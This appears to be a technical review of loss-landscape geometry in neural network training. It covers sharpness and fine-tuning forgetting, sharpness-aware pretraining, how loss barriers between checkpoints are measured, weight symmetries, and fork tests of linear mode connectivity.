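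Rofin and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability during fine-tuning more to learning-rate decay than to the amount of pretraining text. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the whole SmolLM3 pretraining run for 500 steps each. The loss of ability jumped exactly where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the internal representations of checkpoints from before that point by a constant amount, and those of later checkpoints by much more.

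Their explanation is that a sharper starting point acts like a higher fine-tuning learning rate. They compared fine-tuning runs at the same training loss in four models with about a billion weights each, and the runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability. Along a single update, representations changed in proportion to the step size while the improvement in loss leveled off, so large steps bring more unwanted change for the same improvement. At a fixed learning rate, starting from later, sharper checkpoints had the same effect as raising the rate.

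The two groups' results seem to conflict. The OLMo-1B checkpoints had different learning rates, so decay could explain the damage there. But Springer and colleagues also pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. The models trained on more text were still more sensitive to noise and fine-tuning, which the final learning rate cannot explain because it was the same in every run.

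The length of the decay might be the cause. A cosine schedule that ends at zero keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for the last 20% of the run, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest of these runs and 26 billion in the longest. If curvature takes time to rise toward the new limit, a longer run gives it more time. Running decays of equal length after stable stages of different lengths would separate the two causes.

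### Pretraining for flatness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed curvature on purpose. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The extra gradient roughly doubles the compute.

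The main experiments used models with 20 to 150 million weights. When 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on computer code to the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss rose by 0.5 nats in the model pretrained with Adam and by 0.1 nats in the one pretrained with SAM. SAM kept its advantage when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the advantage did not arise just because SAM trains more slowly and earlier checkpoints are more robust.

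Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a decay over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest tested, gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. All these runs used 192 billion tokens, so the length of the decay matters even when the amount of text is fixed. This supports Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

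Watts and colleagues then applied SAM only during the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, which lasted 50 billion tokens. The model scored 42.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 43.2 for one trained with the usual recipe. It lost 31% less ability than the usual model after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset, and 40% less when its weights were compressed to 4 bits. It showed no advantage after fine-tuning on a dataset about music.

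The paper's test of the curvature explanation gave mixed results. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning direction in models with 60 million weights. But the quadratic approximation usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and it was least accurate after long pretraining and at high fine-tuning learning rates, the conditions in which overtraining does the most damage. Lower curvature probably explains the direction of the effect but doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

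Sharpness can also fall in ways that don't help the model. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that ordinary SAM often makes language models worse at predicting text, even with twice the compute. They split SAM's effect into a part that changes how the loss responds to the model's outputs and a part that changes how the outputs depend on the weights. The two parts were roughly balanced in image models, but the first dominated in language models.

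The output part of the curvature shrinks as the model becomes more certain, whether or not the favored token is correct, so a model can easily reduce it by becoming overconfident. Singh and colleagues designed a version of SAM that leaves out this part, and it improved validation loss over Adam for models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Watts and colleagues also found that ordinary SAM gave a similar or worse pretraining loss, and its benefit appeared only after the model had been changed.

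### Relative critical sharpness and the data mix

Fine-tuning lowers one loss and may raise another, so Kalra and colleagues extended critical sharpness to two losses. They take the update direction from the fine-tuning loss, $L_2$, and find the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises the pretraining loss, $L_1$. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by this learning rate. In the quadratic approximation, it equals

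$$\lambda_c^{1\to2}\approx\frac{\Delta\theta_2^{\top}H_1\,\Delta\theta_2}{\Delta\theta_2^{\top}g_1},$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the update direction for fine-tuning, and $g_1$ and $H_1$ are the gradient and Hessian of the pretraining loss.

The denominator of relative critical sharpness measures how much the fine-tuning update also helps with pretraining text. If this overlap shrinks to a tenth while the curvature stays the same, relative critical sharpness rises tenfold. A high value can therefore come from the two tasks needing different weight changes rather than from high curvature. This is useful for choosing data, because both conditions limit how far the model can move without forgetting.

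Kalra and colleagues tested mixes of web text and mathematics on OLMo 2 7B at the end of its main stage. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks they measured. Adding web text lowered it. When the mix was almost all web text, the mathematics and general-knowledge tests limited the learning rate instead. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, which allowed the largest step without harming any of the tasks.

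Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on different mixes and at different learning rates, for a billion tokens each. School mathematics improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the region where the pretraining loss stays low. General knowledge held up best inside that region. The best compromise had about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%. For AI2's full mid-training mix, the same method suggests 60% web text instead of the 47% that AI2 used, but they did not train a model to check. One successful prediction on one model is promising, and making it took far less compute than the training runs that confirmed it.

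### Sharpness and the quality of a model

Resistance to fine-tuning damage is different from being a good model in the first place, and sharpness predicts the latter poorly. Shivagunde and colleagues tried to predict the average test scores of 90 checkpoints from their validation loss, from eight geometric and spectral measures, or from both. They fitted the prediction without one model size or one training method, then tested it on the models they had left out:

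| Predictors | Correlation on a new model size | Correlation on a new training method |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric and spectral measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

Geometric measures alone predicted the test scores much less accurately than the loss did, and adding them to the loss helped only a little. Even this small gain is probably overstated, because Shivagunde and colleagues picked the eight measures that correlated with the test scores in the same direction at all three model sizes. The models they later held out had therefore already influenced the choice.

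A model's margin-to-spread ratio, computed from the tokens it predicts correctly, may also predict its robustness to changes in its weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measured how large a weight perturbation raised the held-out loss by 0.05 or 0.1 nats in each of 72 pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights. The size of this perturbation had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ratio across all models. It was higher among models trained with the same optimizer, at 0.92 or more for Muon and just under 0.9 for AdamW.

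## How is the loss barrier between two checkpoints measured?

The loss barrier between two checkpoints is the highest loss among blends of their weights, minus a reference level set by the losses of the two checkpoints. Measuring it takes only forward passes. Researchers use two reference levels, which can give very different barriers for checkpoints from the same training run. The barrier also has an exact relation to the Hessian, which shows why high sharpness at both checkpoints does not imply a barrier between them.

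### The procedure

For two checkpoints with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

1. Choose a grid of values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For each $\alpha$, build a model with the weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B$. Blend all the weights in the same proportion, including embeddings, biases and the scaling factors of normalization layers.
3. Compute the loss $L(\alpha)$ of each blend on the same held-out text.
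4. Subtract the reference level from each loss and take the maximum.

Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaWiSE*, published a complete scan. Their model matches sounds, images and text and is not a language model, but the procedure is the same. They fine-tuned it in two ways from a shared checkpoint, then blended the results:

| $\alpha$ | Loss (nats) | Straight line between the ends | Loss minus straight line |
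|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 2.35 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.66 | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| 0.6 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 3.68 |
| 0.7 | 4.99 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
| 0.8 | 4.64 | 1.01 | 3.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.88 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |

The barrier is 4.02 nats. At its peak, the blended model's loss is slightly higher than the 4.85 nats that uniform guessing would give on this task.

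### Two reference levels

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the mean of the two end values. They worked with classification error, but later papers apply the same formula to the loss:

$$B_{\text{mean}}=\max_\alpha L(\alpha)-\tfrac12\big(L(0)+L(1)\big).$$

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtracted the straight line that joins the two end losses, as in the table:

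$$B_{\text{line}}=\max_\alpha\big[L(\alpha)-(1-\alpha)L(0)-\alpha L(1)\big].$$

The two definitions agree if the two checkpoints have the same loss. Within one run, the later checkpoint usually has a lower loss. Suppose the losses are 4.0 and 3.4 nats, and the loss falls in a straight line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. The loss never rises, so $B_{\text{line}}$ is zero. But $B_{\text{mean}}$ approaches 0.3 nats, because the mean of the two losses is 3.7 and blends close to the earlier checkpoint have losses close to 4.0.

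The size of this false barrier also depends on the grid spacing. If the maximum excludes the endpoints, the false barrier is 0.24 nats with steps of 0.1 and 0.294 nats with steps of 0.01. In general, a fine grid gives a $B_{\text{mean}}$ of at least half the difference between the end losses. Shivagunde and colleagues use $B_{\text{mean}}$ for consecutive checkpoints, so early in training, when the loss falls quickly, part of any barrier they measure comes from ordinary progress.

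$B_{\text{line}}$ can also be positive without a hill. In another of the scans by Jain and colleagues, the loss fell throughout, from 6.94 to 1.09 nats, but the curve bulged 0.30 nats above the straight line between the two end losses. $B_{\text{mean}}$ would have been 2.9 for the same scan. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) uses "barrier" in a third sense, for a stretch of the line along which the loss increases. Neither formula tests for that directly. Comparing the peak with the higher of the two end losses is a simple way to find a real hill, so a published barrier is most useful when the whole curve is included.

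### The relation to curvature

Let $d=\theta_B-\theta_A$ be the difference between the checkpoints and $\theta_s=\theta_A+sd$ a point on the line between them. Differentiating the loss twice along the line gives

$$L''(s)=d^{\top}H(\theta_s)\,d ,$$

which is the curvature in the direction of $d$ times the squared distance between the checkpoints. Call the loss minus the straight line the excess, $E(\alpha)$. Subtracting a straight line doesn't change the second derivative, so $E''=L''$, and $E$ is zero at both ends. These facts determine it completely:

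$$E(\alpha)=-\int_0^1 G(\alpha,s)\;d^{\top}H(\theta_s)\,d\;ds,\qquad G(\alpha,s)=\min(\alpha,s)\,\big(1-\max(\alpha,s)\big).$$

To verify this, split the integral at $s=\alpha$ and integrate each part by parts:

$$\int_0^\alpha s(1-\alpha)L''(s)\,ds=(1-\alpha)\big[\alpha L'(\alpha)-L(\alpha)+L(0)\big],$$

$$\int_\alpha^1 \alpha(1-s)L''(s)\,ds=\alpha\big[-(1-\alpha)L'(\alpha)+L(1)-L(\alpha)\big].$$

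The terms with $L'(\alpha)$ cancel in the sum, leaving $-E(\alpha)$. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* applies the same calculus to a single training step and writes the change in loss in terms of a weighted average of the Hessian along the step.

If the curvature is constant, the integral gives $E(\alpha)=-\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^{\top}Hd$, which is $-d^{\top}Hd/8$ at the midpoint. Positive curvature therefore puts the loss below the straight line between the two endpoint losses. Since $G$ is never negative, $E$ can be positive only if $d^{\top}Hd$ is negative somewhere between the checkpoints. Negative curvature at some points doesn't guarantee that $E$ is positive, because positive curvature elsewhere on the path can outweigh it.

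The curvature at the checkpoints doesn't affect the barrier, because $G$ is zero at $s=0$ and $s=1$. For the midpoint, $G$ rises linearly from both ends to a peak of $\tfrac14$ at $s=\tfrac12$. There can therefore be a high barrier between two flat checkpoints, or none between two very sharp ones. Sharpness also measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest, which may have little to do with the direction of $d$.

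A barrier scan measures the curvature along the line as a by-product. With grid spacing $h$, the second difference

$$\frac{L(\alpha+h)-2L(\alpha)+L(\alpha-h)}{h^2}$$

approximates $d^{\top}Hd$ at $\alpha$. In the table above, this gives about 59 at $\alpha=0.3$ and −141 at $\alpha=0.8$. The curvature is positive up to 0.4 and negative from 0.5 on. Putting all nine second differences into the formula, with a sum in place of the integral, gives back the excess of 4.02 at $\alpha=0.7$.

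The formula also implies that if the checkpoints are a distance $D$ apart, the Hessian must have an eigenvalue of $-8B_{\text{line}}/D^2$ or lower somewhere on the line between them. For a barrier of 0.5 nats at a distance of 10, this is only −0.04, because weak negative curvature is enough to produce a barrier if it extends over a long distance. Hessians of language models commonly have some negative eigenvalues, so finding one at a checkpoint is not evidence of a barrier nearby.

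Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, give an approximation that seems to contradict all this:

$$E(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)\;d^{\top}\big(\alpha H_A+(1-\alpha)H_B\big)d ,$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians at the two ends. Here, sharper ends mean a higher barrier. The sign differs because they assume that both ends are minima, where the slope is zero. The slope along the line then starts and ends at zero, so the curvature must average to zero, and any positive curvature near the ends requires negative curvature in between.

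Their toy loss $(\theta-1)^2(\theta+1)^2$ has minima at −1 and 1. Its second derivative is 8 at both minima and −4 halfway between them, where the loss is 1. The approximation predicts a barrier of 4, while the exact integral gives the correct value of 1. Their predictions for trained image classifiers were roughly the right size. But a checkpoint in the middle of pretraining is not a minimum, and the loss usually still slopes downward toward later checkpoints. Between such checkpoints, the approximation could predict a barrier even if the loss curves upward along the whole line.

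### Grid spacing and narrow peaks

*Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 grid points as the convention. Frankle and colleagues used 30. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, after finding that the loss there differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001 for their image classifiers. This shortcut is risky when the checkpoints have different losses or curvatures. In the scan in the table, the midpoint gives 2.77 nats, while the true peak is at least 4.02.

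The curvature formula also applies between neighboring grid points. If $d^{\top}Hd$ is never below $-c$ in a gap of width $h$, the loss there can rise at most $ch^2/8$ above the line joining the two points. With $c=141$ and $h=0.1$, the grid could miss a rise of up to 0.18 nats. Halving the spacing reduces this to a quarter. However, the estimate of $c$ comes from the same grid, so the grid could still miss a very narrow peak.

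A coarse grid can miss narrow features near the ends. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, blended image classifiers after matching up their neurons, and found that accuracy rose briefly close to each end before dropping toward the middle. They measured this rise at a distance of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.0075 from the end, depending on the width of the network. The gains were small, averaging 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points, and they are improvements in accuracy, not loss barriers. Still, a grid with steps of 0.1 would miss two of the three distances. It is sensible to scan coarsely first, then add points around the blend with the highest loss and near both ends.

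### Noise, distance and normalization

Every blend should be tested on the same text. A difficult passage then raises the loss of all the blends by a similar amount, and most of that error cancels when the reference level is subtracted. If each blend were tested on different text, the errors would be independent, and taking the maximum loss could produce a false barrier. For example, if each loss had a random error of 0.01 nats, nine points on a flat line would show a barrier of about 0.015 nats on average. One remedy is to find the peak using half of the text and measure its height on the other half.

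No standard threshold exists for treating a barrier in the loss as zero. Frankle and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues both allow two percentage points of classification error for noise, but that margin can't be converted into nats. For a language model, the barrier is easier to interpret as a relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A barrier of 0.02 nats is a 2% increase in perplexity, and 0.5 nats is a 65% increase.

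Distance matters because $d^{\top}Hd$ grows with its square. Two pairs of checkpoints, each 1,000 steps apart, may have very different barriers just because a higher learning rate moved the weights further in one of the intervals. Reporting $D$ next to the barrier makes this visible. But a small distance doesn't guarantee a small barrier. In the study by Jain and colleagues, two models differed by only 0.7% of the length of their weight vector (leaving out one unusually large set of weights), and the midpoint loss was still 0.60 nats above the straight line.

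Some barriers come from batch normalization, which many image classifiers use. It stores averages of the network's internal signals during training. These averages don't fit a blended model, so the model can fail because of them rather than because of its weights. Researchers usually recompute the averages for each blend or replace the batch normalization layers, as Jain and colleagues did. Language models normally use layer normalization or its variant RMSNorm, which work from the current input and store no averages.

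Blending can also shrink the weights. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) point out in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that averaging two independently trained networks reduces the variance of the weights in each layer. If two weight vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $\rho$, their average has $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times that length. The average keeps 71% of the length if the vectors are perpendicular and 99.5% if their similarity is 0.98. The shrinkage is therefore large for unrelated models and negligible for neighboring checkpoints. Normalization corrects the scale of the signals that enter a layer, but smaller query and key weights still make attention less selective.

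### What a scan costs

Scanning 11 points with 10 million tokens each requires forward passes on 110 million tokens, which take as much compute as training on about 37 million. Measuring sharpness with 100 Hessian-vector products on the same text takes about 80 times as much compute as the scan. Neighboring pairs share a checkpoint, so scanning all 153 pairs of consecutive checkpoints from a Pythia model requires 1,531 evaluations. At 10 million tokens each, these take 1.7% of the compute used to train the model. Far less text is often enough. Shivagunde and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 examples.

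The program also needs both sets of weights in memory or on disk. As when adding random noise to the weights, it should work in 32-bit precision so that rounding doesn't erase small differences.

### Weight symmetries

Two models can compute the same function and still have a large loss barrier between them, because their weights can be arranged differently. For example, a network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, with input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two networks, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every $x$.

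Reordering the neurons in this way is called a permutation symmetry. Two training runs from different random starting points may learn the same feature in different neurons. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, with the right permutation, most solutions found by training would have no barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three methods for finding good permutations and removed the barrier between large image classifiers, but not between narrow ones.

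Transformers have more symmetries than this. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list the following:

- The model can store its attention heads, or the neurons in a feed-forward block, in any order.
- In each head, an invertible matrix applied to the query weights cancels against its inverse transpose applied to the key weights, although some position encodings restrict the choice of matrix. A similar pair of changes works for the value and output weights.
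- Once the scaling factors of the normalization layers have been absorbed into neighboring weights, the signal that runs through all the layers can be rotated, provided that every layer reading or writing it makes the matching rotation.

The choice of alignment method greatly affected the barrier between independently trained Pythia models. For models with a billion weights, the barrier was 4.60 nats without alignment and 4.75 after a standard matching of the weights. Searching instead for the transformations of both models that gave the lowest loss along the line between them reduced it to 0.23. These transformations leave each model's predictions unchanged, so most of the original barrier came from the arrangement of the weights. An unaligned barrier between models from different random starts is therefore poor evidence that they learned different things.

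Researchers normally compare checkpoints from one run without aligning their neurons, because training changes the weights gradually and neuron 17 at step 50,000 is the continuation of neuron 17 at step 1,000. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) supports this indirectly by showing that a single permutation can align two whole training runs, giving low barriers between their networks at each step. If neurons kept swapping positions within a run, one permutation would not work throughout.

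The loss has no slope along continuous symmetries such as rotations, so plain gradient descent with small steps barely moves in those directions, but Adam's rescaling can cause some drift. Repeating a scan after aligning the checkpoints would show whether this drift contributes to a barrier between distant checkpoints.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Comparing consecutive checkpoints shows the shape of the loss over one short interval of training. A barrier means that the loss has negative curvature somewhere on the straight line between them, even if the optimizer took a path around the region of higher loss. The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so it is best to keep the interval fixed or repeat the measurement with several intervals.

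A dip in the loss between consecutive checkpoints suggests that training is bouncing between the walls of a valley, and that averaging the checkpoints would lower the loss. With the toy loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$, suppose one checkpoint is at $x=0.1$ and the next at $x=-0.1$, both with $y=0$. Both losses are 0.5, and the loss halfway between is zero. Here $d^{\top}Hd=0.2^2\times100=4$, which gives an excess of $-4/8=-0.5$. Both definitions of the barrier give zero for this dip, so the lowest excess is worth recording along with the highest.

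Comparing each checkpoint with the final model can show when the run entered a region where loss falls along the straight line to the final model. Comparing only consecutive checkpoints cannot replace this, because training may follow a curved valley with no barrier between neighboring checkpoints, even though the straight line from the first checkpoint to the last crosses a hill.

$B_{\text{mean}}$ is especially misleading in this comparison because the end losses differ most. If the loss falls steadily from 10.8 nats at the random start to 2.8 at the end, $B_{\text{mean}}$ approaches 4 nats even though the path has no hill. The absence of a hill is also weak evidence that two checkpoints have much in common. Vlaar and Frankle cite an early finding that the loss falls along the whole path from the random starting weights to the trained model for a simple network trained to recognize handwritten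 digits. The same network trained on points arranged in spirals had a barrier higher than its starting loss.

The fork test checks whether the rest of training could still have ended in a different region. Frankle and colleagues, who introduced it as instability analysis, copied a network at step $k$, trained both copies to the end with different random data orders, and measured the loss barrier between the two final networks. Repeating this for several values of $k$ shows when the order of the remaining data stops affecting which region training ends in. The two final losses are usually almost equal, so the choice of reference level hardly changes the measured barrier.

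Later forks leave less time for the copies to move apart, which could by itself explain a falling barrier. Frankle and colleagues checked this by training the copies for the full number of steps after every fork, and the results hardly changed. The optimizer and learning-rate schedule do affect the barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues trained small networks from a shared random start and found that Adam with a high learning rate gave a barrier of 2.86 percentage points in test error. Warmup reduced it to 0.23. The copies in a fork test should therefore keep the original optimizer state and learning-rate schedule.

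The scan itself takes little compute, but the extra training takes a lot. Forking a Pythia run at 10% and training two copies to the end would take 1.8 times the compute of the original run, or 0.9 times if the original run serves as one of the copies. Measuring the barrier before the copies finish training may give an answer sooner. When Singh, Adilova and colleagues forked an image classifier after its first few passes through the data, a barrier appeared between the copies within another 10 to 20 passes and remained until the end of training.

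## When do barriers appear or vanish during pretraining?

In image classifiers, two copies of a network that split early in training usually end up with a loss barrier between them, while copies that split later do not. The change happens somewhere between 1.5% and 20% of the way through training. It isn't clear when this change happens in language models. Shivagunde and colleagues measured barriers directly between pretraining checkpoints, but only in models with up to 350 million parameters and with one run per method. Most of the other evidence comes from fine-tuning, averaging weights, or comparing finished models.

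### Fork tests on image classifiers

Frankle and colleagues reported the first fork tests in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They used three random starts and three data orders for each network, and counted two copies as connected if the barrier in classification error was below two percentage points.

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected if forked after | Share of training |
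|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

When they forked at step 0, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. The table is for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any fork point they tried.

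Scaled to Pythia's 143,000 steps, the same range would run from about step 2,100 to step 28,600. There is little reason to expect the range to apply to language models, because ResNet-20 had trained on every image about five times by step 2,000, whereas a language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times.

Frankle and colleagues also applied the fork test to pruned networks. They removed the smallest weights from trained networks, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step, and trained again. The sparsest networks reached full accuracy only if forked copies of them stayed connected. The early change therefore matters for how well a pruned network can train, as well as for the shape of the loss.

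Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, looked for other changes at the same time. In their classifiers, two or three passes through the data were enough to determine the basin where training would end. They also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If the kernel stays constant, the network trains exactly like its linear approximation.

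The kernel changed rapidly at first and then at a slow, steady rate. Within three or four passes through the data, it was about three times as good for learning the task as the kernel at random initialization. Linearized training with the current kernel matched full training once 15% to 45% of the run was over. Because the kernel stopped changing rapidly at about the same time as the barriers disappeared, Fort and colleagues described training as a short chaotic phase followed by a stable one.

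Large early weight changes could cause both the barriers and the changes in the kernel, so the match in timing doesn't show that a changing kernel causes barriers. Meterez and colleagues found part of the same pattern in language models, where a linear approximation of the network became accurate late in training, but only when the learning rate fell.

### How small a change is enough?

In a fork test, the copies receive different data at every step after the fork, so a barrier can come from the state of the network at the fork or from the noise that follows. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to some step, copied it, and slightly changed one copy's weights. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, so any barrier at the end had to come from that change.

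Near random initialization, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. This sensitivity fell quickly during training. Wider networks, shallower networks and more warmup all reduced it, but no combination of them removed it near initialization. Later in training, a large enough change could still produce a barrier in networks where ordinary data-order noise did not.

Stability is therefore a matter of degree. The step at which barriers vanish in a fork test depends on both the network's state and the noise in the rest of training. A run with small batches and a high learning rate could become stable later than a less noisy run of the same model, so it is hard to define a single end to the chaotic phase.

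The word "chaotic" is also used loosely here. In a strictly chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way. Distance and barrier were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general, so the distance between two checkpoints is not a reliable substitute for a barrier scan.

Some of the early sensitivity may affect how the neurons are arranged more than what the network learns. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the permutation of neurons that best aligns two networks changes most early in training. If a tiny change causes two neurons to swap roles, the final networks can compute much the same function and still have a loss barrier between them.

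### Forks of pretrained language models

Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and OLMo in this way. Pretrained networks in general tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones. Tolerance varied a lot between tasks, and language models with more pretraining were sometimes less stable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that barriers vanish early and never return, but it fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make language models easier to damage in fine-tuning.

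These experiments start from a pretrained model and then change both the data and the learning rate, so they don't show whether two copies that simply continued pretraining would stay connected.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* reports the closest result from pretraining, that a tiny change in the weights soon altered many of the model's top predictions. The study compared predictions, and two models can disagree on many of these without a loss barrier between them, especially where several next words are about equally likely. Forking a very small model such as Pythia-14m at steps 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 30,000 and measuring the barriers between the resulting models would take little compute and start to fill this gap.

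### Barriers between consecutive checkpoints

Shivagunde and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five low-rank methods in models with 60, 130 and 350 million weights. The loss barrier between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart shrank over training for every method, and was higher for CoLA and ReLoRA than for the rest. They published these barriers as a color map without numerical values, so only the trend is usable.

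The trend could arise without any hill between the checkpoints, because $B_{\text{mean}}$ counts part of the ordinary fall in loss as a barrier. Kiss and colleagues state this definition only for models with nearly equal losses. The height of a real hill, measured from the higher of the two ends, is

$$\max_\alpha L(\alpha)-\max\big(L(0),L(1)\big)=B_{\text{mean}}-\tfrac12\,\big|L(0)-L(1)\big| ,$$

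where the maximum over $\alpha$ includes both ends. Suppose the loss falls from 5.0 to 4.4 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and from 3.54 to 3.53 over the last 1,000 steps. If there is no hill in either interval, $B_{\text{mean}}$ still approaches 0.3 nats in the first and 0.005 in the second. These numbers are invented, apart from the final loss, which is about that of the ordinary 60-million-weight model. They show that a sixtyfold decline can come from a flattening loss curve alone.

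The published trend does not establish that barriers between neighboring checkpoints existed early in pretraining and then vanished. Subtracting half the difference between the two checkpoints' losses from each measured barrier would show whether they did, and the scan already provides those losses.

The barriers are also not comparable between model sizes, because an interval of 1,000 steps was 10% of the run for the smallest models, 5% for the middle ones and less than 2% for the largest. The difference between methods is hard to interpret too. ReLoRA periodically merges its low-rank matrices into the main weights and starts new ones, which might disrupt the path of training. CoLA places a nonlinear function between its low-rank matrices, so a straight line between two CoLA checkpoints runs through a different kind of weight space. Shivagunde and colleagues did not test either explanation.

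Of the eight measures used to predict test scores, the consecutive barrier correlated most strongly with them, with rank correlations of −0.69, −0.70 and −0.55 for the three model sizes. Each figure pools checkpoints from different stages of training. Barriers fell during training while scores rose, so a negative correlation would appear even if the barrier gave no information beyond the training step. A fairer test would compare the barriers of different models at the same step and the same loss.

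### Barriers between training methods

Barriers were much larger between models trained by different methods. Shivagunde and colleagues found barriers of about 2 to 8 nats between such models at the same training step, at all three sizes. The barriers grew throughout training. The researchers left CoLA out of this comparison because its matrices cannot be multiplied out into ordinary weights.

In models with 60 million weights, the barriers between ordinary training and the low-rank methods were higher than those between any two low-rank methods. This gap narrowed at the larger sizes. Among the low-rank methods, Fira had the lowest barrier to ordinary training at every size, and SLTrain was the most isolated.

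By the end of training, the loss did rise between the endpoints, and the endpoints' unequal losses explain very little of these barriers. The largest difference in final loss between any two of the compared methods was 0.54 nats, between Fira and ReLoRA at 350 million weights. The correction for this difference is half of it, or 0.27 nats.

The barriers between models trained with different methods are harder to interpret. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that each method converges to a distinct basin, but they did not compare two runs of the same method with different data orders, which might show barriers just as high. In the fork tests on image classifiers, both copies of a network were trained with the same method, yet for most networks split at step 0, the error rate on the path between the copies rose as high as random guessing. Two different methods change the weights differently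 from the first step, so their models split at least that early.

The arrangement of the weights could also account for much of the barrier between models trained with different methods. Li and Shen measured a barrier of 4.60 nats between separately trained Pythia models, which is within the range found between methods, and alignment removed most of it. For models with 160 million weights, they report barriers near zero after alignment. Aligning the models from different training methods would show how much of their separation remains.

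The barrier may also grow over time simply because the end models improve. A uniform guess over the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.4 nats. If the blended model is always about that bad while the two end models improve from 6 nats to 3, the barrier grows from 4.4 to 7.4 nats, even if the end models move no further apart. A barrier of 8 nats above end losses of about 3 would put the blend near 11 nats, slightly worse than uniform guessing. When the blend is this bad, the size of the barrier mostly reflects how good the end models are.

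### Averaged weights as indirect evidence

Developers often average the weights of several models. The average of two models is the midpoint of a barrier scan, so if the averaged model works well, there cannot be a high barrier at that point. Weight averaging therefore provides evidence about barriers in models too large for most researchers to train.

For example, the final OLMo 2 7B model is the average of three mid-training runs that AI2 started from one checkpoint. The average would have been useless if its loss had been several nats higher than the loss of the individual runs. This was in effect a fork test that found no barrier that large, but the copies had already shared about 99% of their training tokens, so the result doesn't show whether barriers appear between forks made early in the run.

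Averaging models during training gives evidence from earlier in pretraining. *DiLoCo* (2023) describes a way to train a language model on groups of machines that rarely communicate. Each group trains its own copy for a while, then the groups average their copies and continue from the result, so each round resembles a short fork test. *DiLoCo* explicitly relies on linear mode connectivity for the averaging, and reports that the method works even when each group has different data.

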